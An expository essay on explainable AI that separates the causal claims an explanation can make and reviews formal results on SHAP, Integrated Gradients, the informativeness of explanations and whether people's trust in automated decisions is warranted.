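# Explanations, causes and trust in automated decisions

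## What it means for an explanation to give the cause of a decision

Machine-learning models now make, or help to make, many decisions that only people used to make, such as when a car should brake and whether a bank should grant a loan. Many of these models are neural networks, which compute their outputs using a very large set of numbers learned from examples. Nobody can read the reason for a decision directly off those numbers, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods that supply an explanation with the decision. A common motive is that developers and regulators expect people to trust a system more readily, and more wisely, when they know why it acted. That expectation depends on whether the explanation gives the real cause of the decision, and "cause" can mean several things.

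Take a self-driving car that brakes near a crosswalk while its display shows the words "pedestrian ahead". At least four causal claims fit those two words:

- The input claim: the pedestrian's pixels in the camera image changed the model's output.
- The internal claim: a part inside the model that registers pedestrians in the scene changed the output.
- The text claim: the sentence itself steered the car, because the model computed its path partly from the words it had just produced.
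- The world claim: there is a pedestrian on the street, and that is a reason to brake.

Each of these four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose a man in a red coat stands behind a fence, well away from the road, and the model mistakes his coat for a brake light. The input claim is true because his pixels changed the output. The other three are false because the pixels acted through the part that registers brake lights, a separate program added the caption afterwards, and the car had no reason to stop. Only the internal claim is true if a shadow on an empty street sets off the pedestrian part. Only the text claim is true if the model produces its sentence before its path and writes "pedestrian ahead" at a deserted crosswalk because most of its training sentences about crosswalks mention pedestrians. Nothing has set off the pedestrian part, but the words make the car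 stop. Finally, suppose a woman steps onto the crosswalk while the car brakes for a parked van beside her. She is a good reason to brake, but the car would have braked without her, so only the claim about a good reason is true.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on a real car's planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. The team replaced the planner's last layer with a layer of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and made the choice of path depend on those concepts alone. At one spot on the test site, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a peak for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the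 same place again, so the mistaken "approaching stopped vehicle" signal apparently caused the stop.

A cyclist produced the opposite result. The car stopped safely every time, but the "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1%. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and separate rule-based safety systems had overruled it. The cyclist therefore caused the car to stop without causing the planner to choose a stop, so anyone explaining "the cause of the braking" has to specify whether they mean the planner or the safety systems.

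The cone test is good evidence that the cone did not cause the decision. It is weaker evidence that the phantom vehicle did, since ruling out one cause does not establish another. For that step, Kenny and colleagues rely on their design, in which the path choice depends only on the concepts. Even then, the name of a concept may mislead. On driving data that the team had held back from training, only 23% of the concept labels' positive detections were correct, so the unit labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" may well respond to other things too.

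Passengers are unlikely to keep the four claims separate. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) collected people's explanations of what self-driving cars did in short video clips, and found that people often described the car as an agent with goals and beliefs, as readily as they did for human drivers. Someone who thinks this way will take "pedestrian ahead" to mean that the car saw a person, understood the danger and stopped for that reason, which combines most of the four claims.

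### Association, intervention and counterfactual

To test any of the claims, we need to know what kind of evidence would settle it. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, with a different question about the braking car at each level.

Association concerns what varies together in observed data. For example, the car may brake more often when a pedestrian is in view. P(brake | pedestrian) is the probability of braking given that a pedestrian is observed.

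Intervention means setting a variable to a chosen value while leaving everything that does not depend on it as it was. For example, someone could place a pedestrian in the scene, or remove one, and see whether the car brakes more or less often. Pearl writes the probability of braking under such an intervention as P(brake | do(pedestrian)), where "do" marks that someone has set the value rather than merely observed it. Clean interventions are hard to make. In another of the road tests by Kenny and colleagues, the driver moved the stuck car away from some parked vehicles to see whether they had stopped it, and it drove on. But moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else on the street.

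A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. For example, when a car has braked with a pedestrian in view, we can ask whether it would have braked had she not been there.

The levels are easiest to tell apart in a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model by four parts: background variables, which the model does not explain; the variables it does explain; a function for each explained variable that computes its value from its causes; and a probability distribution over the background variables. To intervene on a variable is to replace its function with a constant and leave all the other functions unchanged.

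A simplified version of the car example shows why association does not settle questions about intervention. Suppose half of all street locations have a crosswalk, and a pedestrian is in view at 80% of the crosswalks and at 10% of the other locations. The car brakes whenever it detects the painted stripes and ignores people altogether. In the driving records, the car brakes in 89% of the scenes with a pedestrian and in 18% of the scenes without one. Anyone who looked only at the records would conclude that it brakes for pedestrians. But if we placed a pedestrian at every location, the car would brake at half of them, and if we removed every pedestrian, it would still brake at half. Crosswalks attract pedestrians and also cause the car to brake, so the two are associated even though pedestrians have no effect on the braking.

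An association can even run in the opposite direction to the causal effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical example in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if no one did. This is because doctors in the example mostly prescribe the drug for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps these patients but harms the rest. The same chapter proves that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", data from one level leave questions at the next level open. More data of the same kind do not help answer them, but knowledge or assumptions about the causal structure do, such as the assumption that no hidden factor affects both variables.

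Working out a counterfactual can require more information than interventions provide. Suppose two cars are affected by glare on the lens, which is present half the time and which nobody records. Car A brakes whenever there is glare. Car B brakes in glare if a pedestrian is present, and brakes without glare if no pedestrian is present. Experimenters who add and remove pedestrians will find that both cars brake half the time in either case, so these experiments cannot tell the cars apart. But if a pedestrian was present on one occasion and the car braked, there must have been glare. Without the pedestrian, car A would still have braked and car B would not. The standard way to compute a counterfactual, used here, is to infer the background conditions from what happened, change the one variable, and work out the result with the background held fixed. This requires the equations that determine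 when each car brakes, which the experiments did not reveal.

Counterfactuals are easier to test on software than on patients. Pearl observes that nobody can re-run a drug trial on the same people to see how they would have fared untreated. A driving model can run again on the same stored image, and Shen (2022) stresses in *Trust in AI* that it will give the same output each time if its random inputs are also fixed. An engineer can therefore blank out the pedestrian in the frame that preceded the braking and see whether the output changes. This answers a counterfactual about the model, but the engineer must still decide what to paint in the pedestrian's place, and the test doesn't show what others on the street would have done without her.

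This assumes that a cause is something that makes a difference under intervention. The view has roots in the philosophical work of James Woodward, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises his account alongside one by Joseph Halpern and Pearl. Halpern and Pearl define the cause of a particular event relative to a structural causal model and a set of circumstances. They define an explanation relative to the situations the listener still considers possible as well. On their definitions, the explanation of the braking depends on what the passenger already knows, although the cause does not. A passenger who has already seen the pedestrian may need to learn something else, such as whether the car had also detected her.

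### Kinds of explanation, and when they are faithful

Developers offer several kinds of explanation that bear on different claims about the braking car. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, measured against a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs. For a refused loan, it might give income a large negative number and years in the same job a small positive one. The Shapley formula, from game theory, is one well-known way to compute the shares. For images, developers usually draw the numbers as a heat map, and the pedestrian lights up if her pixels scored highly. Heat maps bear on the input claim. Many are computed from the gradient, which measures how much the output would shift if each pixel changed very slightly. Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that such a map holds only locally and may look quite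 different after a change to a single pixel.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A typical example is, "If your income had been 4,000 higher, the bank would have granted the loan." Attributions, heat maps and counterfactual explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning that a procedure outside the model's decision-making produces them after training.

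An account of internal parts, such as the concept display in the cone test, concerns what happens between input and output and bears on the internal claim. (The three levels apply there as well, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use them to sort evidence about language models.)

A stated reason is text in which a model explains its action, before or while acting. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) presented an early system that produces such text, along with more than 6,900 video clips that people had annotated with explanations such as "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". The paper distinguishes rationalizations, which justify behavior after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. It aims for the introspective kind by tying the text to the image regions that the network weights most.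 But the annotators wrote the training sentences after watching video, without access to the driving model, so the sentences record what an onlooker would consider a sensible reason.

In another paper titled *Position*, Karimi (2026) argues that all such explanations answer causal questions, so a correct one must match the causal model of the system the question is about. For example, asking why most successful loan applicants are men is a question about the world, while asking how a lending model weighs income is a question about the lending model. Karimi thinks researchers disagree so much about explanation methods because they rarely try to find the causal model needed to choose between those methods. The argument seems right for questions about causes, though an explanation may also have other uses, such as pointing a doctor to similar cases.

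An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds reasonable but has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the explanation's faithfulness has legal consequences.

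People cannot tell that an explanation is unfaithful just by reading it, because they would need to know already how the model worked, and then they would not need the explanation. Researchers also cannot infer that an explanation is faithful because it helps users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking maps and make better decisions as a result, even though every map misrepresents what the classifier used. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

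An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies and so leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of repeatedly showing that another method is sometimes unfaithful.

### From explanation to trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behavior. A passenger relies on the car by leaving it to brake, and stops relying on it by taking over. Trust and reliance often occur together, but an operator can trust a system without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on. *Trust Us* notes that the other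 definition most often cited in the field treats trust as an intention, and proposes that people form this intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. People can rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See give the examples of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Trust should therefore match what the system can do, preferably for each function separately. A driver might trust the same car at a marked crosswalk in daylight but not on an unlit road.

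With these terms in place, the usual case for explaining automated decisions comes down to a short argument:

1. People are right to trust a decision if it had the right causes.
2. An explanation shows what the causes were.
3. So people are right to trust a decision that comes with an explanation showing the right causes.

Some prominent organizations hold a strong version of this view. Shen quotes the US standards institute NIST as saying that explainability is necessary for establishing that an AI system is trustworthy, and Google as saying in its guidance that interpretability is crucial to trust.

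Lipton lists trust and causality separately among the things people want from interpretable models, along with transferability to new settings, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. By causality he means something close to the world claim: researchers hope that the associations a model learns will suggest real causal links, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, which experiments can then test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) also lists the two separately, but there causality means that a predicted change in the output will occur in the real system. A method can therefore support causality in one sense but not the other, and neither sense includes trust.

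Lipton also points out that if trust were just confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model would deserve trust without any explanation. Shen defends this position with the examples of doctors who rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who check their pulse after getting a pacemaker but gradually stop worrying. Shen considers the ability to run a model at will and observe its behavior both necessary and sufficient for trust, and insight into the model's workings neither necessary nor sufficient.

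Good performance can justify trust, but only if the evaluation resembles the cases that will come later. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, where they describe trust based on behavior as trust in the evaluation. The toy car that brakes for painted stripes would pass every test at a crosswalk but fail to stop for a child who runs into the road between two crosswalks. Causes matter to trust mainly because they determine what happens in untested situations, and many situations on a road are untested. Shen concedes part of this, accepting that insight into a model can reduce the amount of test data needed and can help when people cannot state exactly what they want from the model.

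A decision can also be bad even when it has the right causes. For example, a car may brake because of a pedestrian but do so too late. Passengers can use a correct explanation only if they know what good reasons would look like, and Jacovi, Miller and colleagues make this knowledge a condition of any trust based on a model's reasoning. Good reasons are easy to recognize when a car brakes at a crosswalk, but much harder to recognize when a model assigns a credit score.

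The same paper proposes an intervention to test whether trust is warranted. A tester measures how much people trust the system, makes the system worse, and measures their trust again. If trust falls, it depended at least partly on how good the system was. If the car is made worse but still shows "pedestrian ahead" each time it brakes, and its passengers trust it as much as before, then the display was reassuring them and their trust did not depend on the car's ability.

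## What mathematics shows about feature attributions

The usual case for explaining automated decisions assumes that an explanation shows what caused them. Feature attributions are a good way to test that assumption because they are calculated with formulas, and researchers can prove what follows from a formula and what does not. Attributions are relevant to the input claim, and the proofs concern how much someone can conclude from them about what the model would do with a different input.

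### The Shapley formula

The best-known attribution method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output in this case and its average output. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, sets out the formula. For a model with d inputs, the share of input j is

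φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. Its parts are as follows:

- S is a set of other inputs whose values count as known, and |S| is the number of inputs in it.
- v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known to have the values they have in this case.
- v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is the change in that expected output when the value of input j becomes known too.
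- The fraction with the factorials is a weight. It is the proportion of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before j. Three inputs have six orderings, and j comes first in two of them, so the empty set has a weight of 1/3.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) also gives the formula as an average over orderings, which is easier to picture. If the inputs are revealed one at a time, input j's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when j is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

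The order matters because the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and no missed payments. Half of all applicants meet each condition, independently, so the model approves a quarter of them. For an applicant who meets both, revealing her income raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, and then revealing her payment record raises it to 1. In the opposite order, the payment record adds 1/4 and income adds 1/2. Each input therefore gets the average of 1/4 and 1/2, which is 3/8, and the two shares add up to 3/4, the difference between her output of 1 and the 1/4 expected before either input is revealed.

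Much of the Shapley formula's appeal comes from a proof that it is the only way to divide the total that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a player who never changes the value of any group gets nothing, two players who always contribute equally get equal shares, and shares from two games add up when the games are combined. However, the formula can require a lot of computation, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each extra input. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion sets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. Software therefore takes samples or uses the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

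### How to fill in an absent input

The formula leaves open what v(S) means in practice. A lending model cannot run on an application with the income missing, so the software has to substitute something for it. There are two common ways to do this.

The conditional version fills in missing inputs with values typical of cases that match this one on the known inputs. If the applicant earns 200,000 and her home value is missing, it uses the home values of people who earn 200,000. This follows the associations in the data. The marginal version uses the home values of all applicants, whatever they earn. This amounts to an intervention, because it sets the known inputs without changing the distribution of the others. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another.

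Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a very small model. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and its output is simply x1. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the case in which both are 1, the expected outputs are:

| Known inputs | Conditional version | Marginal version |
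|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x2 alone is known. Under the conditional version, if x2 is 1, x1 must also be 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Adding x2 therefore changes the expected output by 1/2 when x2 comes first and by 0 when it comes second, so x2 gets the average, 1/4. x1 also gets 1/4. Under the marginal version, adding x2 changes nothing in either order, so x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. Only the marginal version matches what the model does, since changing x2 never changes the output.

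The conditional result only seems to break the rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. The rule applies to v, and knowing x2 changes v. The uniqueness proof guarantees a fair division of v, whatever v is, but does not show whether v describes the model.

The toy car from the previous section, which brakes for painted stripes but not for people, shows the same error in a setting where it could mislead passengers. In a scene with both a crosswalk and a pedestrian, and with the same figures as before, the conditional version assigns about 0.31 to the crosswalk and about 0.19 to the pedestrian, although the pedestrian has no effect on the braking. The marginal version assigns 0.5 to the crosswalk and 0 to the pedestrian.

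Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version by distinguishing the features of a person or street from the numbers fed into the program. The features may affect one another in ways nobody has worked out, but the numbers cause the program's output however the features are related, and an engineer can change one number without changing the rest. The marginal calculation needs no other causal knowledge, so researchers can test the input claim without a theory of how the world works.

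According to *FADO* (2026), the marginal version of Shapley values matches an intervention only on a flat causal graph, where no feature affects any other, and the graph that produced the data is generally not flat. Some researchers build a causal graph of the world into the Shapley calculation, as in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), but that changes the question from how the model works to how the world works.

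Rozenfeld attributes the misplaced credit to the conditional version treating a correlation as a causal effect in both directions. With two correlated inputs, it gives the same shares as an average of two causal stories, one in which x1 produces x2 and one in which x2 produces x1. In the small model above, x1 would get the whole 1/2 in the first story and x2 would get it in the second, which averages to 1/4 each. Rozenfeld concludes that nobody should use the conditional version when inputs are correlated.

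Kumar and colleagues describe the view that indirect influence is worth detecting. A lending model that never receives an applicant's race may still use their neighborhood as a proxy for it, and an auditor would want to know. But the measured influence depends on which inputs the auditor lists. In the small model, x1 gets 1/2 if it is the only input listed, 1/4 if the list includes one idle copy, and 1/6 if it includes two, even though the model's behavior doesn't change. Two auditors could reach different figures for the same lender only because one of them counted a redundant column.

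Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but computed it with marginal ones because these were easier to handle. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition, and they wrote partly to stop others from changing it in an attempt to improve it. Practice has moved toward their view. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for tree models, use the marginal calculation by default.

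### The cost of breaking the correlations

The marginal version has its own serious drawback, which is that it mixes values from different cases and so often runs the model on inputs that could not occur. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 who holds a driver's license. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third input is always the product of the first two, so almost any replacement value for the third breaks that rule. For a driving model, the equivalent might be a camera image that shows the lower half of a pedestrian with a hedge from another image above it. The training data contained no such inputs, and the model's outputs for them may be close to arbitrary, yet these outputs have the same weight in the attribution as any others.

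Even the small example has this problem. To compute the marginal shares, the software must run the model with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, a pair that never appears in the data. A second model that outputs x2 instead of x1 would give the same output on every case that occurs. Its marginal attributions would be the opposite, though, because the two models differ on cases that never occur. Both sets of attributions correctly describe how each function behaves under intervention, but a bank that only sees real applicants may still wonder why they matter.

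A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between real data and the artificial inputs that SHAP creates. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate when applied to real people but not when applied to the artificial inputs, so the explanations look fair.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22", but for the input claim, the case for the marginal version seems stronger. Its trouble comes from how the model behaves where there is little data, which an engineer can at least examine, whereas the conditional version can give credit to an input that does nothing. Ease of understanding is a poor guide to choosing a version. The variant that analysts found clearest in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) draws each absent input separately, as if the inputs were unrelated, and produces even more impossible combinations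 than the ordinary marginal version.

### Why an attribution may not reveal how the model responds

A refused applicant will probably take a positive number next to her income to mean that earning more would help, and a zero to mean that her income made no difference. Experts reason this way too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who analysed cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment affects survival.

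Even in a linear model, a feature can have zero attribution when changing it would change the output, or positive attribution when raising it would lower the output. When a model has only one input, the attribution is the output for this case minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the output is f(x) = x, the baseline values average 0, and the case is x = 0. The attribution is 0 − 0 = 0, yet raising x raises the output. Now suppose the output is f(x) = −x, with the same baseline, and the case is x = −1. The attribution is 1 − 0 = 1, yet raising x lowers the output. An attribution compares the case with the baseline, so neither its sign nor its size measures how the output responds to a small change in x.

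These two examples show only that the natural reading is wrong. A reader who knew that the model was a straight line could do better. For f(x) = −x, she could divide the attribution of 1 by the input's difference from the baseline average, which is −1, and recover the correct slope of −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no reading, however careful, always works for flexible models.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers every attribution method that meets two conditions, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity requires that, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. Integrated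 Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average for each input by the difference between that input's actual and baseline values. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, although they expect a similar result to hold.

The theorem is framed as a hypothesis test. Someone wants to know how the output depends on one input within a certain distance of its current value, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a credit score. She sees only the model's attributions and has to decide between "rises" and "falls". She may use any rule, including a randomized one. Her specificity is the probability that she answers "rises" when the score does rise, and her sensitivity is the probability that she answers "falls" when it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each probability on the model for which it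 is lowest.

Under the theorem, specificity can never exceed 1 minus sensitivity, so the two can never add up to more than 1. A person can reach that total without looking at the attributions. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "falls" gives 0 and 1. "No better than random guessing" in the theorem therefore means that no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. People who use attributions aren't necessarily wrong half the time, and may be right about a great many models.

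Suppose a loan applicant earns 40,000 and the baseline consists of two reference applicants, who earn 20,000 and 60,000. Between 35,000 and 45,000, model A adds one point to the credit score for every extra thousand, and model B subtracts one. Both give the applicant a score of 50. The attribution to income is 50 minus the average score of the two reference applicants, so it is 0 for both models if they both give those two people 50, and 20 if they both give them 30. The calculation doesn't use the slope at 40,000, so the attribution cannot reveal it. The proof uses the same method, changing the model's outputs away from the case of interest to give the attribution any desired value.

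The device depends on two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values farther away. This nearly always holds, since the baseline is typically the training data or an all-black image. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Common neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not, so the theorem does not cover them.

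Simpler methods can do better on narrow questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always correctly indicates whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, while complete and linear methods can get this wrong because they depend on a baseline that may be far from the input. The gradient has no such guarantee for larger changes.

### Whether the worst case is typical

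Nobody trains a lending model to defeat an attribution method, and real training may tend to produce well-behaved models for which the natural reading works. The theorem alone cannot rule this out. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies.

One calculation is for an average model instead of the worst one. It uses a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the curve's slope there more than a quarter of the time. For example, the curve x² − x is rising at x = 1, but its attribution there is −0.75 if the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75.

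The other reply is a set of experiments with ordinary neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. The team trained ten networks on each dataset and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They then changed the input to check the predictions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two related local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images, where each input was a single pixel. These results suggest that the theorem is more than a curiosity, but they concern small networks and particular questions. Later tests against known causes show more fully how the methods fail in practice.

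### When an explanation carries information

If attributions fail for flexible models and succeed for linear ones, a person must know something about a model before she can learn anything from its explanations. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows what she must know for several kinds of explanation.

One definition of an informative explanation starts from a class of functions that represents a person's background knowledge, such as "some decision tree" or "a decision tree with at most five levels". When the person sees the model's prediction for one case, she can rule out every function in the class that gives a different prediction. When she also sees the explanation, she can rule out every function that would have produced a different one. The explanation is informative if it tells her something about other cases that the prediction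 alone did not. More exactly, there must be a probability above zero that, on a random sample of other cases, the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone left possible.

An explanation meets this weak requirement if it rules out some possible model behavior in even a tiny region around the case. An explanation that only repeats the prediction, such as "the bank refused the loan because the model's output was a refusal", is perfectly faithful but fails because it rules out nothing about how the model behaves around the case.

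Besides gradients, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, Günther and colleagues study anchors. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies, such as "income below 30,000 and at least one missed payment", together with its precision, which is the share of all cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision. Their main results are these:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
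|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on how steep it is; any polynomial | The gradient is limited in size and in how fast it can change; the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
| Marginal SHAP | A decision tree of any depth; a sum of such trees, one for each input | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, if precision is below 100% | The tree has limited depth, or precision is 100% |
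| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function, if a closer change might exist | The tree has limited depth, or the counterfactual is the closest possible |

All the failures occur because a function that can change abruptly can match an explanation in a tiny part of the input space and do anything elsewhere. A gradient describes the slope at one point, and a change in the function too small to notice can give it any slope there. An anchor with 95% precision doesn't identify the 5% of cases where it fails, so the decision in any particular case remains uncertain. A counterfactual such as "an income 4,000 higher would have been enough" gives the decision at a single point. If no smaller change would have reversed the decision, the applicant also learns that the decision would have stayed the same in every case in between. But practical software looks for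 a nearby change by trial and error and can't guarantee that it has found the nearest.

The most surprising result is that SHAP can fail to show how a small change in an input would affect a sum of trees. These models are usually considered ideal for SHAP, because it recovers exactly how much each input's own tree adds to the output relative to that tree's average. For income, this amount describes the tree's value at only one income. If the tree can have any number of branches, its value at an income one dollar higher could be anything.

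Günther and colleagues prove that the methods in the middle column stay uninformative even with explanations for any finite number of cases (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap). This counts against the common practice of averaging SHAP values over many cases to get an overall picture of a model.

Limiting a model's complexity makes explanations informative again, but how informative depends on the limit. The proof for trees uses the fact that a tree with K levels has at most 2 to the power K endpoints. The explanation starts to rule out some possibilities once a sample is large enough to use all of them. That takes about 32 cases at five levels but about a million at 20, where the guarantee would mean little to someone who wants to know about her own next application.

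Günther and colleagues note that their negative results apply to tabular data and do not yet extend to text or language models. Their definition of an informative explanation also counts only what a person can exclude with certainty. Someone with good grounds to think that a model is probably smooth might learn something from an explanation that the theorem classes as uninformative. They leave such probabilistic reasoning to later work. They also call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Based on the table, they advise anyone who supplies an explanation to also supply facts about how simple or stable the model is. A lender who sends only a list of SHAP values leaves out what the applicant needs to interpret them.

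### Rankings of correlated inputs

Many attribution reports rank the inputs without giving the numbers. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can do all three of the following: agree with the importance scores of whichever model it describes, stay the same when the developer retrains the model, and place one input above the other in every pair.

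Their example is a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Suppose income scores higher in the model from one training run, but the debt ratio scores higher in a model trained on the same data from a different random starting point. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking must also stay the same after retraining, income comes first for both models, which contradicts the second model's scores. The proof uses only this argument, and the authors have checked it by computer.

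The theorem assumes that training can produce either order of the two inputs. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property and derive it from symmetry, meaning that the inputs play interchangeable roles in the data and the training method involves chance and has no built-in preference between them. Under exact symmetry, each order comes up half the time. Real inputs are rarely interchangeable, but the theorem only needs both orders to be possible. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also found that the order becomes stable once one input has a sufficiently larger effect than the other, but their simulations give inconsistent results for how much larger it must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the effects, the reversal rate is 48% in one set of runs and zero in another.

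This theorem concerns a family of retrained models, whereas that of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to a single fixed model. (Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties.) For one refused loan, only the model that made the decision matters, and its ranking may be right for that model even if retraining would reverse it. The instability matters when a bank presents the ranking as a lasting fact about its applicants or its lending policy. It also matters to the applicant, whose refusal letter might give either her income or her debts as the reason, depending on a random number the developer never considered.

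Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie when two inputs come out about equal. They recommend at least 25 models, which they say brings reversals below 1%. The average is more stable, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it may misdescribe the one model that refused the loan.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly, without attributions. A user states exactly what they want to know about the model, then runs it on enough altered inputs to find out. To learn whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, for example, the user would change the watermark many times and check whether the diagnosis changes.

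This comes with a guarantee if the output cannot change too fast. Let L be the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. The tester wants to know whether moving an input by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε. She picks n altered values at random and runs the model on each. If the input has no effect, she never reports one, so her specificity is 1. If it has an effect of at least ε, her probability of detecting it is

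sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

The reason is that a slowly changing output cannot jump to ε at a single point. It must depart from its usual value over a range of inputs, so each random trial has some chance of landing in that range. With L = 1, a change of 5% in the input and an effect of 1% in the output, each trial succeeds with a probability of 0.4, and five trials detect the effect 92% of the time. Knowing L would not help SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because the impossibility result still holds for models with such a limit.

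The number of model runs needed rises steeply when inputs vary together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That figure is consistent with the number of runs multiplying by about 2.5 with each additional input, and at that rate 20 inputs would take some 200 million. They show that no method can do much better in the worst case, although faster ones may exist for models with a known structure. The tester also has to know L, or at least a safe upper limit for it, which is seldom easy to find for a large neural network.

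If one run of a driving model takes a tenth of a second, 20,000 runs take a little over half an hour. An engineer studying a stored image can wait that long, but a car has only a moment before it shows its passengers an explanation. Nobody could test all the combinations of a million pixels. A narrow question takes far less computation, since painting out the pedestrian in one particular way requires only one more run.

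## Causes in the model and causes in the world

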